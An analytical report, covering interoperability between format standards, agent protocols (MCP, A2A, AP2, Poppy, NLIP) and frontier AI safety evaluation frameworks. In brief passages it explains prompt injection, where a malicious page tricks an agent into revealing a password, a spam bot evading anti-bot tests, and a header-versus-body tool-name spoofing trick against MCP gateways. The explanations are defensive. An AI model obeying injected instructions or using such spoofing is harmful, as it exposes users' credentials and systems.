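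Those cartridges were for Nintendo's own console. Economists also cite a converter that Atari developed to let its customers play Nintendo's games. Nintendo blocked it by asserting its rights in an encryption chip. The converter would have worked in only one direction, so Nintendo's customers would not have gained access to Atari's games. Established firms can use the same tactic. *Manipulating interface standards as an anticompetitive strategy*, by MacKie-Mason and Netz, describes how a consortium could use one-way interface standards against competitors. The dispute over Intel and USB 2.0 is about whether Intel did this.

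### Digital formats with several winners

*Strategies for Tomorrow's 'Winners-Take-Some' Digital Goods Markets* (Kemerer, Liu and Smith, 2013) argues that digital markets will often have several winners, because files can be converted between formats at almost no cost and with little loss of quality. By contrast, copying a VHS tape to Betamax was slow and reduced the quality. The paper expects exceptions where copy protection prevents conversion or where conversion is imperfect, as with Microsoft Word documents.

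The main evidence on translators between rival standards is *Standards Competition in the Presence of Digital Conversion Technology*, in which Liu, Kemerer and colleagues analysed prices and sales of six flash memory card formats from January 2003 to August 2006. Each format needed its own slot, but a cheap reader plugged into a computer could copy files between them. Cards in the more popular formats sold at higher prices, which suggests a network effect. As more people bought readers, that premium shrank and the market became less concentrated.

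However, the formats did not coexist for long. The SD Association (2010) put the SD format, one of the six, at nearly 80 per cent of the market by January 2010. Digital Camera World's *Happy 20th birthday SD cards* gives it 90 per cent a decade later. One likely reason is that a card reader could copy the photos but couldn't make a Sony card fit a camera with an SD slot, so anyone who wanted to reuse their cards still had to care about the format. Card readers may have delayed the market's shift to one format, but they did not prevent it.

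Image formats have coexisted for longer. In April 2012, 72.4 per cent of the top million websites used JPEG, 67.3 per cent used GIF and 55.6 per cent used PNG, according to Kemerer and colleagues. W3Techs' *Usage statistics of image file formats for websites* (2026) puts PNG at 76.5 per cent in July 2026, JPEG at 70.7, the newer SVG at 67.0 and GIF at 14.2. But this is mostly multi-homing, since browsers can display all of these formats. The formats also have partly different uses. JPEG suits photographs, while SVG suits diagrams that have to look sharp at any size.

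### Language models as universal translators

Walled gardens are closed platforms, such as social networks that don't let users take their contacts elsewhere. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that these platforms stay closed partly because connections are expensive to build and partly because owners profit from locking users in.

Marro and Torr think agents built on language models change both. An agent can read the documentation of two services, work out which fields correspond and write a program that converts data from one format to the other. If a platform offers no interface for programs, the agent can click through the website as a person would. This would make connections between services "much cheaper and effectively unavoidable" and weaken the network effects that protect dominant platforms. They want researchers to embrace the change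 while building safeguards.

For this to work, translation has to be cheap, accurate enough and hard for platforms to prevent.

The most convincing argument for translators is their low running cost. Once a model has written a converter, the converter runs as ordinary code, so nobody has to pay for a model to read each message. Having a model click through a website instead is less efficient. But converters also cost money to maintain, since a small change to either service can break them in ways that are hard to trace.

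On accuracy, Marro and Torr cite WebArena, a test of tasks on websites. The best score rose from 8.87 per cent in March 2023 to 71.6 per cent in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24 per cent. But completing a web task is different from converting data without loss. Marro and Torr warn that agents can invent links between fields or omit critical ones, and that nobody may notice. A converter that handles 100,000 messages a day and gets 99.9 per cent of them right still gets 100 wrong every day, which is acceptable for restaurant reviews but not for prescriptions.

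The third premise is the weakest. Marro and Torr argue that a sufficiently advanced agent can replicate anything a human can do on a computer. Even if that is true, platforms can make it expensive or take the agent's developer to court. Atari replicated Nintendo's signals but still lost in court. Many websites' terms prohibit automated access, although enforcement is inconsistent, and the internet company Cloudflare sends suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages. Such defences can fail, as when AkiraBot, a spam program that wrote its messages with OpenAI's models, got past the tests meant to stop bots and spammed more than 80,000 websites. But such incidents also give platforms a good reason to block agents in general.

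Using agents as translators also creates a security risk. Unlike a conventional converter, an agent can follow instructions it finds in the data, so a malicious web page can trick it into revealing a password. Marro and Torr also accept that lock-in could move to the companies that supply the agents, which might favour services that pay them.

Language models will probably make it worthwhile to build many more connections between services, especially where both services want them. The models are less likely to open up a platform whose owner is determined to keep it closed and can afford lawyers.

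### A standard built on translation

The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) applies the same idea to messages between agents. Ecma International, the body that standardised JavaScript, adopted it in December 2025. Its developers explain in *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (Xing, Topaloglu and colleagues, 2026) that most protocols fix a message's structure in advance, so a change at one end can break the connection. An NLIP sender can write in ordinary language, and the receiver uses its own AI model to turn the text into whatever its software needs.

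An NLIP message has three required fields, which could contain "text", "English" and the text itself. It can also carry labelled submessages, for example to mark one address as the pick-up point and another as the drop-off. Gateways can translate between NLIP and other protocols, so NLIP could serve as a common form. Connecting six protocols would then take six converters instead of the 15 needed to link every pair directly.

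Xing and colleagues warn of "semantic drift", in which context disappears or the receiver misreads it. They recommend structured submessages and validation rules where appropriate. Those precautions bring back some of the fixed structure that NLIP was supposed to avoid.

They also ran the same three-agent customer-support job on NLIP and on A2A, which has fixed fields for tasks and their stages. In the lightweight coordination stage, the A2A software kit's delays were 8.4 to 9.6 times as long as NLIP's on two Apple computers, and about 4 times as long on a faster one. Setting up connections caused most of the gap. When the programs reused connections, A2A's delays were 2.75 times as long as NLIP's on one machine and 1.27 times as long on a faster one. A more optimised version of A2A had delays 4.1 to 4.3 times as long as NLIP's.

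These timings leave out the AI models, which do NLIP's translating. If the overhead fell from 90 milliseconds to 10 but each model took two seconds to interpret a message, few users would notice. The comparison also doesn't measure whether the agents understood each other. A more useful test would send a thousand instructions through each protocol and count how many arrived with every condition intact.

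It is too early to say how widely developers will use NLIP. AG2, an agent-building toolkit with more than a million downloads a month, added support for it in April 2026, but many AG2 users may never turn NLIP on.

### Fifty dollars, once

Suppose someone allows an agent to make one purchase of up to 50 dollars. The permission passes through a translator to a payment system whose format has no field for the number of purchases.

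| Condition | Original permission | After translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | 50 | 50 |
| Currency | US dollars | US dollars |
| Number of purchases | 1 | No field |

The translated permission is valid, so no program reports an error. The agent can spend 200 dollars in four purchases of 50 dollars each without breaking any rule the payment system checks.

The translator could refuse to pass on the permission. It could write "once" in a comments field, but a payment system that checks only the amount would ignore it. It could also enforce the one-purchase limit itself by issuing a 50-dollar payment code that expires after one purchase. That works as long as the agent has no other way to pay.

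Translating the permission back and comparing it with the original would reveal a missing condition but not the problem with the comments field, because "once" would come back unchanged even though nothing had enforced it.

NLIP could carry the word "once", since ordinary language can express almost any condition. But its messages have no dedicated field for spending limits, and the receiver still has to convert the sentence into a form its payment software accepts. If that software doesn't count purchases, the condition is lost at that step instead. Marro and Torr propose signed permission documents and a program that checks each action against them. That would help only if the document had a field for the number of purchases and every purchase went through the same checker.

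Both sides also have to agree on what "once" means. Two systems could both have the right field but differ on whether a failed payment uses up the permission or a refund restores it.

The issuer of an X.509 certificate, the kind that secures websites, can mark a condition as critical, and software that doesn't recognise that condition must reject the certificate. Payment formats for agents could adopt the same rule, so that a lost or unfamiliar condition would stop the purchase.

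Translation usually works well enough for photos, search requests and product descriptions, because people can often spot a mistake and fix it easily. Spending limits, deadlines, identities and prohibitions must mean exactly the same thing in both standards. If translation drops a condition from a permission, the result is a broader permission that looks normal.

### Converting evaluation results

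Differences in method between tests are much harder to reconcile than differences in format. A program can easily put two institutes' scores into the same file layout, or turn a failure rate of 30 per cent into a success rate of 70 per cent.

Suppose one institute gives a model a single attempt at each hacking task, while another gives it ten and counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Someone who knows only that a model scored 20 per cent on the first test can't predict its score on the second. If the model has an independent one-in-five chance on every attempt at every task, it should score about 89 per cent, but if it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, it will score 20 per cent again.

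Conversion in the other direction is possible if the second institute shares the result of every attempt, because anyone can then estimate the single-attempt score on its tasks. Institutes that want comparable results should share these records as well as the final percentages.

If two AI tests use different tasks, researchers can run both on the same models and see how the scores correspond. American universities compare scores on two admissions exams, the SAT and the ACT, using tables built from students who took both. But there are far fewer AI models than students to build such a table from. A developer might also train a model to do well on one of the tests, and the table would then be wrong for that model, even if it worked for all the others.

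## Agent protocols from 2024 to 2026

MCP is the clear leader for connecting agents to tools, and A2A for handing work from one agent to another, so these two kinds of protocol have needed few translators between protocols so far. Payment, discovery and customer permission still have rival protocols. A single order for fish can involve most of these functions.

### An order of salmon

Saboo and Overholt (2026) build an example agent for a restaurant in *Developer's Guide to AI Agent Protocols*. The agent checks the restaurant's salmon stock, asks for the day's wholesale price and orders more fish if stock is low.

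The agent first uses an MCP server, a program that presents the restaurant's stock database in MCP's format. The server lists each tool's name, purpose and accepted inputs. The agent's model picks a tool called "check_inventory" and fills in "salmon". The software around the model sends the request, and the server replies that 3 pounds are left.

Servers sometimes need an answer from the user to complete a request, such as confirmation before deleting files. Since July 2026, they have returned the question in place of a result, and the agent's software then repeats the original request with the answer attached. Servers can send a question only while handling a request, so users don't get unprompted questions.

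The agent now needs a price from a supplier. Each A2A agent can publish an Agent Card, a short file at a standard address on its website. The card lists the agent's skills, the versions of A2A it supports and the kind of sign-in it requires. The restaurant's agent reads the card, sees that this supplier quotes fish prices, and asks for 10 pounds of salmon.

Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, use the same example to explain how the supplier's agent can respond. It answers a simple question with a message. It handles a longer job as a task, during which it can report progress, deliver a document such as a quote, or pause to ask for more information. If the supplier has no salmon, the agent can suggest a substitute.

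To place the order, the agent uses the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google and Shopify developed with several large retailers. It reads another file on the supplier's site, then sends a checkout request with the currency, the products and the quantities. Each operation has a unique key, so if the connection fails and the agent resends the request, the supplier can recognise the repeat and avoid shipping twice.

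The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also from Google, records who approved the spending. The restaurant's owner creates a mandate, a machine-readable permission that lists the approved merchants and expires at a set time. The agent then creates a second mandate for one basket at one price, 294 dollars in the example. If the price is above the owner's limit, the second mandate stays unsigned until a manager approves it.

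Saboo and Overholt explain that the owner sets a spending limit, but the owner's mandate in their sample code contains no amount, only the programmer's comment "auto-approve under limit". A payment system receiving this mandate could check the merchant and the expiry time but could not enforce a limit. The omission may just be a tutorial shortcut, since AP2 was at version 0.1 and the code only simulated the signature.

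### Identity and permission

| Protocol | How it shows who is acting | How it limits what they can do |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | The agent's software signs in through OAuth, the system behind many "Sign in with..." buttons | The sign-in grants named permissions, and the agent's software controls which servers it uses |
| A2A | The Agent Card states the required sign-in, and its publisher can sign the card | The receiving agent decides, and can pause a task to ask for authorisation |
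| UCP | The request links to a profile of the agent | Each side declares which features it supports |
| AP2 | A person with authority signs the mandate | The mandates set merchants, an expiry time and a price |

The signature on an Agent Card shows that nobody has changed the card since the publisher signed it, but not that the agent has the capabilities listed on the card.

MCP has a security problem that gets worse as more tools support the protocol. One agent may hold logins for dozens of servers, each with its own sign-in service, and a malicious service could trick the agent into handing over a login code meant for another. The July 2026 revision requires the agent's software to check which service issued a code before using it, but sign-in services don't yet have to identify themselves in their replies. The maintainers expect a later version to reject replies that don't identify the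 service.

None of the four protocols checks whether a particular purchase is a good idea. They can transmit the owner's conditions, but someone still has to set sensible ones.

### The record

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP |
| April 2025 | Google launches A2A |
| 23 June 2025 | The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, takes over A2A |
| August 2025 | IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merges into A2A |
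| 9 December 2025 | The Linux Foundation forms the Agentic AI Foundation, and Anthropic gives it MCP |
| March 2026 | A2A version 1.0 |
| 28 July 2026 | MCP's largest revision |
| 17 August 2026 | A2A moves into the Agentic AI Foundation |

Secondary accounts disagree on some of these dates, perhaps because A2A changed host organizations twice. The Linux Foundation (2025) announced the first move on 23 June. The Agentic AI Foundation reported the second on 17 August in *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), the same day Axios published *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Some accounts give 20 August, the date the foundation published Jones and Blount's article. The abbreviation ACP is also confusing because it can mean IBM's protocol or OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol, which is for shopping.

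OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all adopted MCP within about a year, although it came from a competitor. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among MCP's users and counted more than 10,000 published MCP servers. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project put monthly downloads of its main software kits at "close to half-a-billion", somewhat above Anthropic's figure. Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, gave a more direct sign of use in the same announcement, saying that agents now make nearly 20 per cent of its monthly interactive queries.

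Membership figures are weaker evidence, since a member may not use any of a foundation's protocols. They can also be wrong. Axios reported that the Agentic AI Foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members at launch to more than 250, but the launch announcement lists 49 members.

The breaking changes of 2026 had practical benefits. MCP used to give each agent a session number. A company that ran its server on several machines had to send all of that agent's later requests to the machine that issued the number, or share session records among all the machines. Now any machine can answer any request. A2A 1.0 added signed Agent Cards, more ways to carry messages and a way for two agents to agree on a version.

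Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare announced support for the new version of MCP on the day it came out. Its breaking changes gave adopters a natural point to leave, since they had to rewrite some of their software anyway. MCP's maintainers plan to publish a new version every six months, with the next two due on 30 March and 28 September 2027.

### Why each job might get one protocol

The argument that each job will end up with a single protocol depends on four conditions. Each new adopter has to make the protocol noticeably more valuable to the others. Adopting it has to take little work or money. The sponsors have to earn their money elsewhere, mainly from AI models, so that they gain more from wide use of the protocol than from restricting it. And rivals have to trust the protocol's owner. If all four hold, adopters gain by joining the leader, and no sponsor has much reason to keep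 supporting a rival protocol.

The network effect is strong for tool calls. A company that builds one MCP server can reach ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and each new server makes all three more useful. The condition about sponsors is also met, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all charge for access to their models. OpenAI had the resources to promote its own tool protocol, but a split would have left its models with fewer tools.

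Ease of support explains why a protocol spreads quickly, but not why its rivals disappear, because toolmakers can easily support more than one. MCP also isn't always easy to support. Its maintainers say that developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation, and those who relied on sessions had to rework their software after July 2026.

Neutral ownership came too late to explain MCP's rise, since Anthropic's main rivals adopted the protocol while Anthropic still owned it. It may matter more for keeping those rivals on MCP. A2A is a better example of neutrality helping a protocol win, because IBM's protocol merged into it two months after Google donated it to the Linux Foundation. But the Linux Foundation already hosted IBM's protocol, and one merger isn't enough to tell whether neutrality or the shared host mattered.

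MCP's lead is therefore probably due mostly to the network effect and to sponsors that sell models. A2A's position is less certain. The Agentic AI Foundation says that more than 150 organisations back A2A and that it is used in finance, supply chains and mobile phones, but does not say how many tasks it handles. A company whose agents all run on one supplier's software may not need a public protocol for delegation.

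### Commerce and payment

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, no single protocol covers a full purchase across the web. Eco's *Agent Payment Protocols Compared* lists six protocols agents used for shopping as of April 2026, including MCP and A2A, and says most working systems combine two or three.

Many of these protocols do different jobs. A shop can't replace AP2 with UCP, because UCP carries the order and AP2 proves that someone approved it. But UCP and OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol can both carry an order from an agent to a shop, so they compete for that job. O'Reilly contrasts a "walled garden" approach to checkout, which suits a single purchase that a person approves on the spot, with the approach from Google, Shopify and their partners, which covers the whole shopping process.

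Another protocol, x402, lets programs pay each other directly, often in digital currency. Vaughn reports that it had processed more than 100 million transactions on Base, a blockchain, by the first quarter of 2026, but that no public audit shows how much of this was payment for goods. An agent that pays a fraction of a cent to look up a fact needs no delivery address or refund policy, so x402 and the card-based protocols could coexist without competing much.

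Payment protocols don't meet the condition about sponsors. Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Coinbase earn money when payments go through their own systems, so each would lose income by accepting a rival's system. Merchants can keep all of these systems in use by supporting several.

Payment companies share an interest in proof of approval. AP2's developers argue that without a common protocol, it is unclear who is liable for a bad transaction and banks can't assess the risk uniformly. Suppose the restaurant's agent orders 100 pounds of salmon instead of 10. The bank, the card network and the supplier all need to know what the owner permitted, whichever network carried the money. A common format for mandates would help them without requiring a common payment system, so it is the part of payment most likely to converge. The Agentic AI Foundation considers it too early to name winners.

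### Discovery, and what a sponsor can charge for

The restaurant's agent could read the supplier's Agent Card because it already had the address. A2A doesn't specify how to find a suitable supplier among thousands. An organisation can use a public catalogue, keep a private list or enter the addresses by hand.

The Agentic AI Foundation names several projects meant to fill this gap, including AI Catalog, AGNTCY, Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) and methods based on DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. AGNTCY began at the network equipment maker Cisco and moved to the Linux Foundation in 2025. It includes a directory of agents and a common format for describing their skills.

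A supplier can list itself in several directories, and an agent can search more than one, so incompatible directories needn't stop them from finding each other. A common listing format would make this easier, but it wouldn't determine which supplier ranks first. Search engines, for example, make a great deal of money from ranking web pages, even though anyone can publish a page in the same open formats.

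The salmon order in the example is worth 294 dollars. A payment company that charged 2 per cent would earn 5.88 dollars. A supplier with a 15 per cent margin would pay up to 44.10 dollars for the top place in a directory if it would otherwise lose the order. No outside seller competes for the stock check that began the process, because the restaurant owns the database. If MCP's owner tried to charge for each query, the restaurant's developers could connect the agent to the database directly.

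A sponsor can therefore gain more from controlling discovery or payment than from controlling tool calls, even though an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for every order. Neely (2026), a business adviser, argues in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* that open standards seldom earn money directly, and that the money tends to go to whoever runs discovery, sets the default permissions and sees the session. He adds that a company that can see sessions across many businesses learns about patterns of demand that no single business can see.

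This also means a sponsor can give a discovery protocol to a neutral foundation and still profit from running the largest directory. The useful figures would be each directory's share of agents' searches and how often its top-ranked supplier gets the order.

### Personal agents

A personal agent works for one customer and deals with many companies. It often signs in with the customer's password, so it can do anything the customer can. A company's main alternative to allowing this is to block the agent. The Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, offers companies options between full access and blocking.

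Under the Personal Agent Protocol, a company publishes a file that lists how agents can sign in and what they can use. The protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* gives the example of a hotel that lets any agent search for rooms, shows reservations only after the customer signs in, and takes a booking only with the customer's approval. Customers normally sign in on the company's own page and choose whether the agent can view the account, make changes or both. Companies can still let an agent sign in with the customer's email address and password.

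Sierra, which sells customer-service agents to companies, announced the protocol on 6 October 2026 with Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others. BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined. OpenAI was absent even though its board chair, Bret Taylor, leads Sierra and the protocol effort.

A competing protocol, Decagon's PACT, arrived the same day. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* says that PACT addresses the same problem of consent. Decagon also sells customer-service agents. A protocol that sends personal agents to a company's own agent could increase demand for both firms' products, so each has a reason to want its own design to win.

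*Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as another rival and notes that Stripe and Shopify already support it. Visa's protocol and Poppy seem mostly complementary, so a shop could reasonably want both. Visa's protocol helps a shop confirm which agent is visiting, while Poppy lets the shop see what the customer has allowed that agent to do.

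Poppy has quickly gained many nominal adopters. *個人代理協議Poppy 1.0登場 Shopify與銀行巨頭搶先支援AI串接* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that shops on Shopify now publish Poppy's file automatically, and that the financial company Mercury lets personal agents check balances and start payments. Most of those shopkeepers probably did not choose this, so a count of participating shops would treat one decision by Shopify as an enormous number of adoptions. Shopify could just as easily switch them all to a different protocol, so this kind of adoption does little to lock Poppy in.

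### Chinese proposals

Two of China's largest technology companies are adopting A2A, which is some evidence that national rivalry is not splitting agent protocols. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Tencent's WeChat is using it to connect to assistants from Huawei and makers of Android phones, so that users can ask the assistant to send a message or start a call. Both the assistant and the app take part in authorisation.

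Chinese developers have also proposed protocols. The Agent Network Protocol uses a W3C standard to give each agent an identifier, and the agent can prove that it controls this identifier without relying on one central platform. The protocol's developers helped start a W3C community group on agent protocols. In January 2026, Alipay introduced the Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol for purchases by agents.

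Payment seems more likely than delegation to stay divided by country. A Chinese phone maker gives up little by adopting A2A, because the specification is open and it can run the software itself. Alipay and Visa, however, each have their own merchants, customers and rules, and their governments regulate them separately. Since two countries can use the same protocol at home for years without connecting, the test will be whether Chinese and Western agents start to hand each other work.

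### The official bodies

MCP and A2A depend heavily on the work of official standards bodies, though neither protocol came from one. The IETF maintains OAuth and the rules for encrypted web connections, and it wrote the check that MCP now uses against misdirected login codes. It also standardised the signature format that A2A uses for Agent Cards. MCP uses a format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) for tracing a request through several systems, which helps engineers find where it failed.

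The IETF set up the Web Bot Auth working group in 2025 to let automated visitors to a website prove who operates them. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on that work. A standards body is well placed to do this, because websites and agent developers both need a shared method and neither side would trust the other to write it.

Several W3C community groups work on agents too. One is developing WebMCP, which lets a website offer its functions to agents as tools, so the agents don't have to click through pages meant for people. Anyone can join a community group, but its reports are not W3C standards. A proposal has to go through a formal working group to become a standard.

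In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST has also asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions. NIST can't make companies adopt the results, but federal agencies often build its guidance into their requirements for suppliers, who then have to follow it.

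The official bodies might help most where the open-source projects leave gaps. When an agent places an order, its authority often passes through MCP, A2A and a payment protocol, and each project controls only its own protocol. A standard for passing on the owner's conditions on that authority unchanged would have to cover all three.

### Claimed support and tested support

A company can say that it supports a protocol when it has only joined a foundation or published a file. Poppy is an example. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports that the files at three Shopify shops and Mercury all used version 0.4 when checked on 17 November 2026. Since version 1.0 is incompatible with 0.4, an agent built only for 1.0 could not use any of them.

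Counting the four files as support for version 1.0 would have been wrong in every case. But four files are a small sample, the version was only days old, and Shopify may be able to update all its shops at once. Signed approvals, and payments tied to them, were still listed as future work.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has gone further towards testing. Since the July 2026 revision, a proposed change to the standard can't become final until the project's conformance suite has a matching test. The project also uses the suite to grade its official software development kits, and reports that its Ruby kit passed every test when it reached version 1.0.

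An MCP request now includes the tool's name twice, once in a header that a company's gateway can read quickly and once in the body. If the header contains "check_inventory" and the body contains "delete_inventory", the gateway might let the request through because the header looks harmless, and the server might then delete the records. A new security rule in the specification requires the server to reject any mismatch, and a tester can check whether it does by sending such a request.

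A conformance test of a software kit doesn't cover everything that developers build with it. The restaurant's developers could use a perfect kit and still give the agent access to every supplier account. And if a rule is badly written, every product that conforms to it will have the same flaw.

The most convincing evidence of compatibility would be two products from different companies completing the same job without custom code. For the salmon order, the testers should include a price above the owner's limit, an expired mandate and a payment request that arrives twice, because a successful purchase alone would show only that the agent can pay.

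### The Interoperable Context letter

In December 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, signed an open letter called Interoperable Context. The letter, last updated on 7 December, calls for customers to be able to move their information from one AI tool to another. It mentions documents, written instructions and skills, which are reusable packages that tell an agent how to do a particular job. The companies promise to adopt existing standards where they can and to develop new ones together.

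Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple are not among the four. Their absence is only weak evidence that they object, because the letter was new and invites others to join. Anthropic created MCP and Agent Skills, two of the four standards that the letter praises, so it already supports much of the programme.

The letter first counts people's "habits and preferences" as part of the context that makes an agent useful. It later makes an exception for conversation histories, memories and personalisation, which it says users and platforms may reasonably expect to stay private within one agent or platform. Privacy is a good reason not to share a person's memories without permission, but a poor reason to stop that person from taking them to another service.

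The exceptions fit the prediction that a firm with as many users as OpenAI will keep whatever makes customers stay. But the letter says that companies should be able to move the instructions they write for their agents, which contradicts it. One possible reason is that these instructions are usually plain text, which a customer can copy anyway.

The letter has no timetable and no test of whether a company has kept its promise. It doesn't say who will settle disagreements over new formats, although it invites companies to join a working group. Suppose a restaurant manager switches to a new assistant after using another for two years. Under the letter, the manager could bring the recipes, supplier list and written ordering instructions. But if the old assistant had learned that one supplier always delivers late on Mondays, the manager would have to remember that and write it down for the new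 one.

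## Safety evaluation frameworks

AI developers mostly settled on one protocol for connecting agents to tools within about a year. They were publishing rules for testing dangerous abilities before that protocol existed, but they still test in different ways. Some parts of their evaluations have converged much more than others.

### The six parts of an evaluation

To find out whether a new model could help a biology student make a weapon, a developer first describes the threat, including who the attacker is, what they already know and how much harm they could do. It then chooses a set of tasks, such as questions about laboratory problems. Next, it tries to draw out everything the model can do, for example by giving it tools and switching off its refusals, a step called elicitation. Finally, it scores the results, compares them with a threshold and takes any required action, such as adding safeguards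 or delaying the release.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes three types of evaluation in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. The first measures what a model can do without its safeguards, and the second measures what it will do with them. The third, an uplift study, measures how much the model helps people. For example, one group of volunteers gets the model, a control group gets only web search, and both attempt the same steps.

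Suppose 20 of 40 volunteers finish a task with the model, compared with 12 of 40 in a control group using web search. The model has raised the success rate from 30 to 50 per cent, which crosses a threshold of 20 percentage points but not a threshold of doubling the success rate. Two developers with identical results could therefore disagree about whether the model is dangerous. If the control group had used last year's model instead of web search, the difference might have been close to zero.

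### One risk in three frameworks

The frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover biological and chemical weapons, so this risk is a good basis for comparing them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describe almost the same attacker in their lower thresholds. A model crosses Anthropic's if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it meaningfully helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat.

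The higher thresholds differ more. Anthropic's covers new weapons with consequences that could be at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a regulated or new biological agent without human help once connected to laboratory equipment. A model that could make a known, regulated agent by itself would therefore reach OpenAI's higher level, but perhaps only Anthropic's lower one.

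The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares the help its model gives a novice with what the tools of 2021 could provide, while the baseline for Anthropic's higher threshold includes access to the best AI models of 2023. The later baseline is harder to beat because some of the help was already available by 2023.

Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level and explicitly decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

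OpenAI describes its biological tasks in some detail. They cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to its release, and test whether a model can use tools to order materials online. Anthropic, by contrast, says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It can therefore replace an outdated test, but outsiders can't tell in advance what result would count as crossing the threshold.

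To elicit a model's capabilities, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the most powerful settings and the best available supporting software. If OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it should also test what further training could add. It treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may later find a better way to use it.

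OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely on their own judgement for the final decision. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, but an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews all the evidence, can ask for more tests, and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

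The frameworks differ most in how each company responds when a model reaches a top threshold. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and recommend ways for policymakers to detect and respond to the most worrying threats. It recommends much stronger security across the industry but won't commit to adopting it unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of the policy did commit Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place.

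OpenAI has already had to apply its Critical level, though for hacking. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached that level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI paused work on the model, and on 18 August it said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the level and described the required safeguards. It released the model later that month.

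In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. A reader in July could have predicted the pause from the framework, but not what would end the pause.

### Grading the frameworks

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compares developers' frameworks with international risk management standards. The frameworks have useful AI-specific features, such as capability thresholds and rules on when to test. But they often leave out how developers define risk, why they chose a threshold, and what a test result implies about the likelihood and severity of harm.

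The last omission matters most for evaluation. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of virology questions correctly. An engineer following an ordinary risk standard would ask how much more likely the model makes an attack and how many people the attack might kill. The score alone is not enough to estimate either, so two developers could agree on the score but reach opposite conclusions about the risk.

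The risk standards have a well-tested vocabulary and decades of use in dangerous industries, but they are often abstract and weren't written with frontier AI in mind. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining them with AI safety frameworks, which seems feasible because each mostly supplies what the other lacks.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research group SaferAI, graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and fall into four equally weighted groups.

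| What SaferAI graded | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |

Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 and Google DeepMind at 20. A company that adopted the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so developers could improve considerably by copying each other. They would gain least in risk analysis and evaluation, where the best practices combined would score only 39 per cent.

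All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a company has kept its promise.

The rankings depend on what the grader counts. SaferAI put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. SaferAI graded only written commitments, while AI Lab Watch also counted things such as safety research. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. It published its reasons for every score, so readers can check whether it was too generous.

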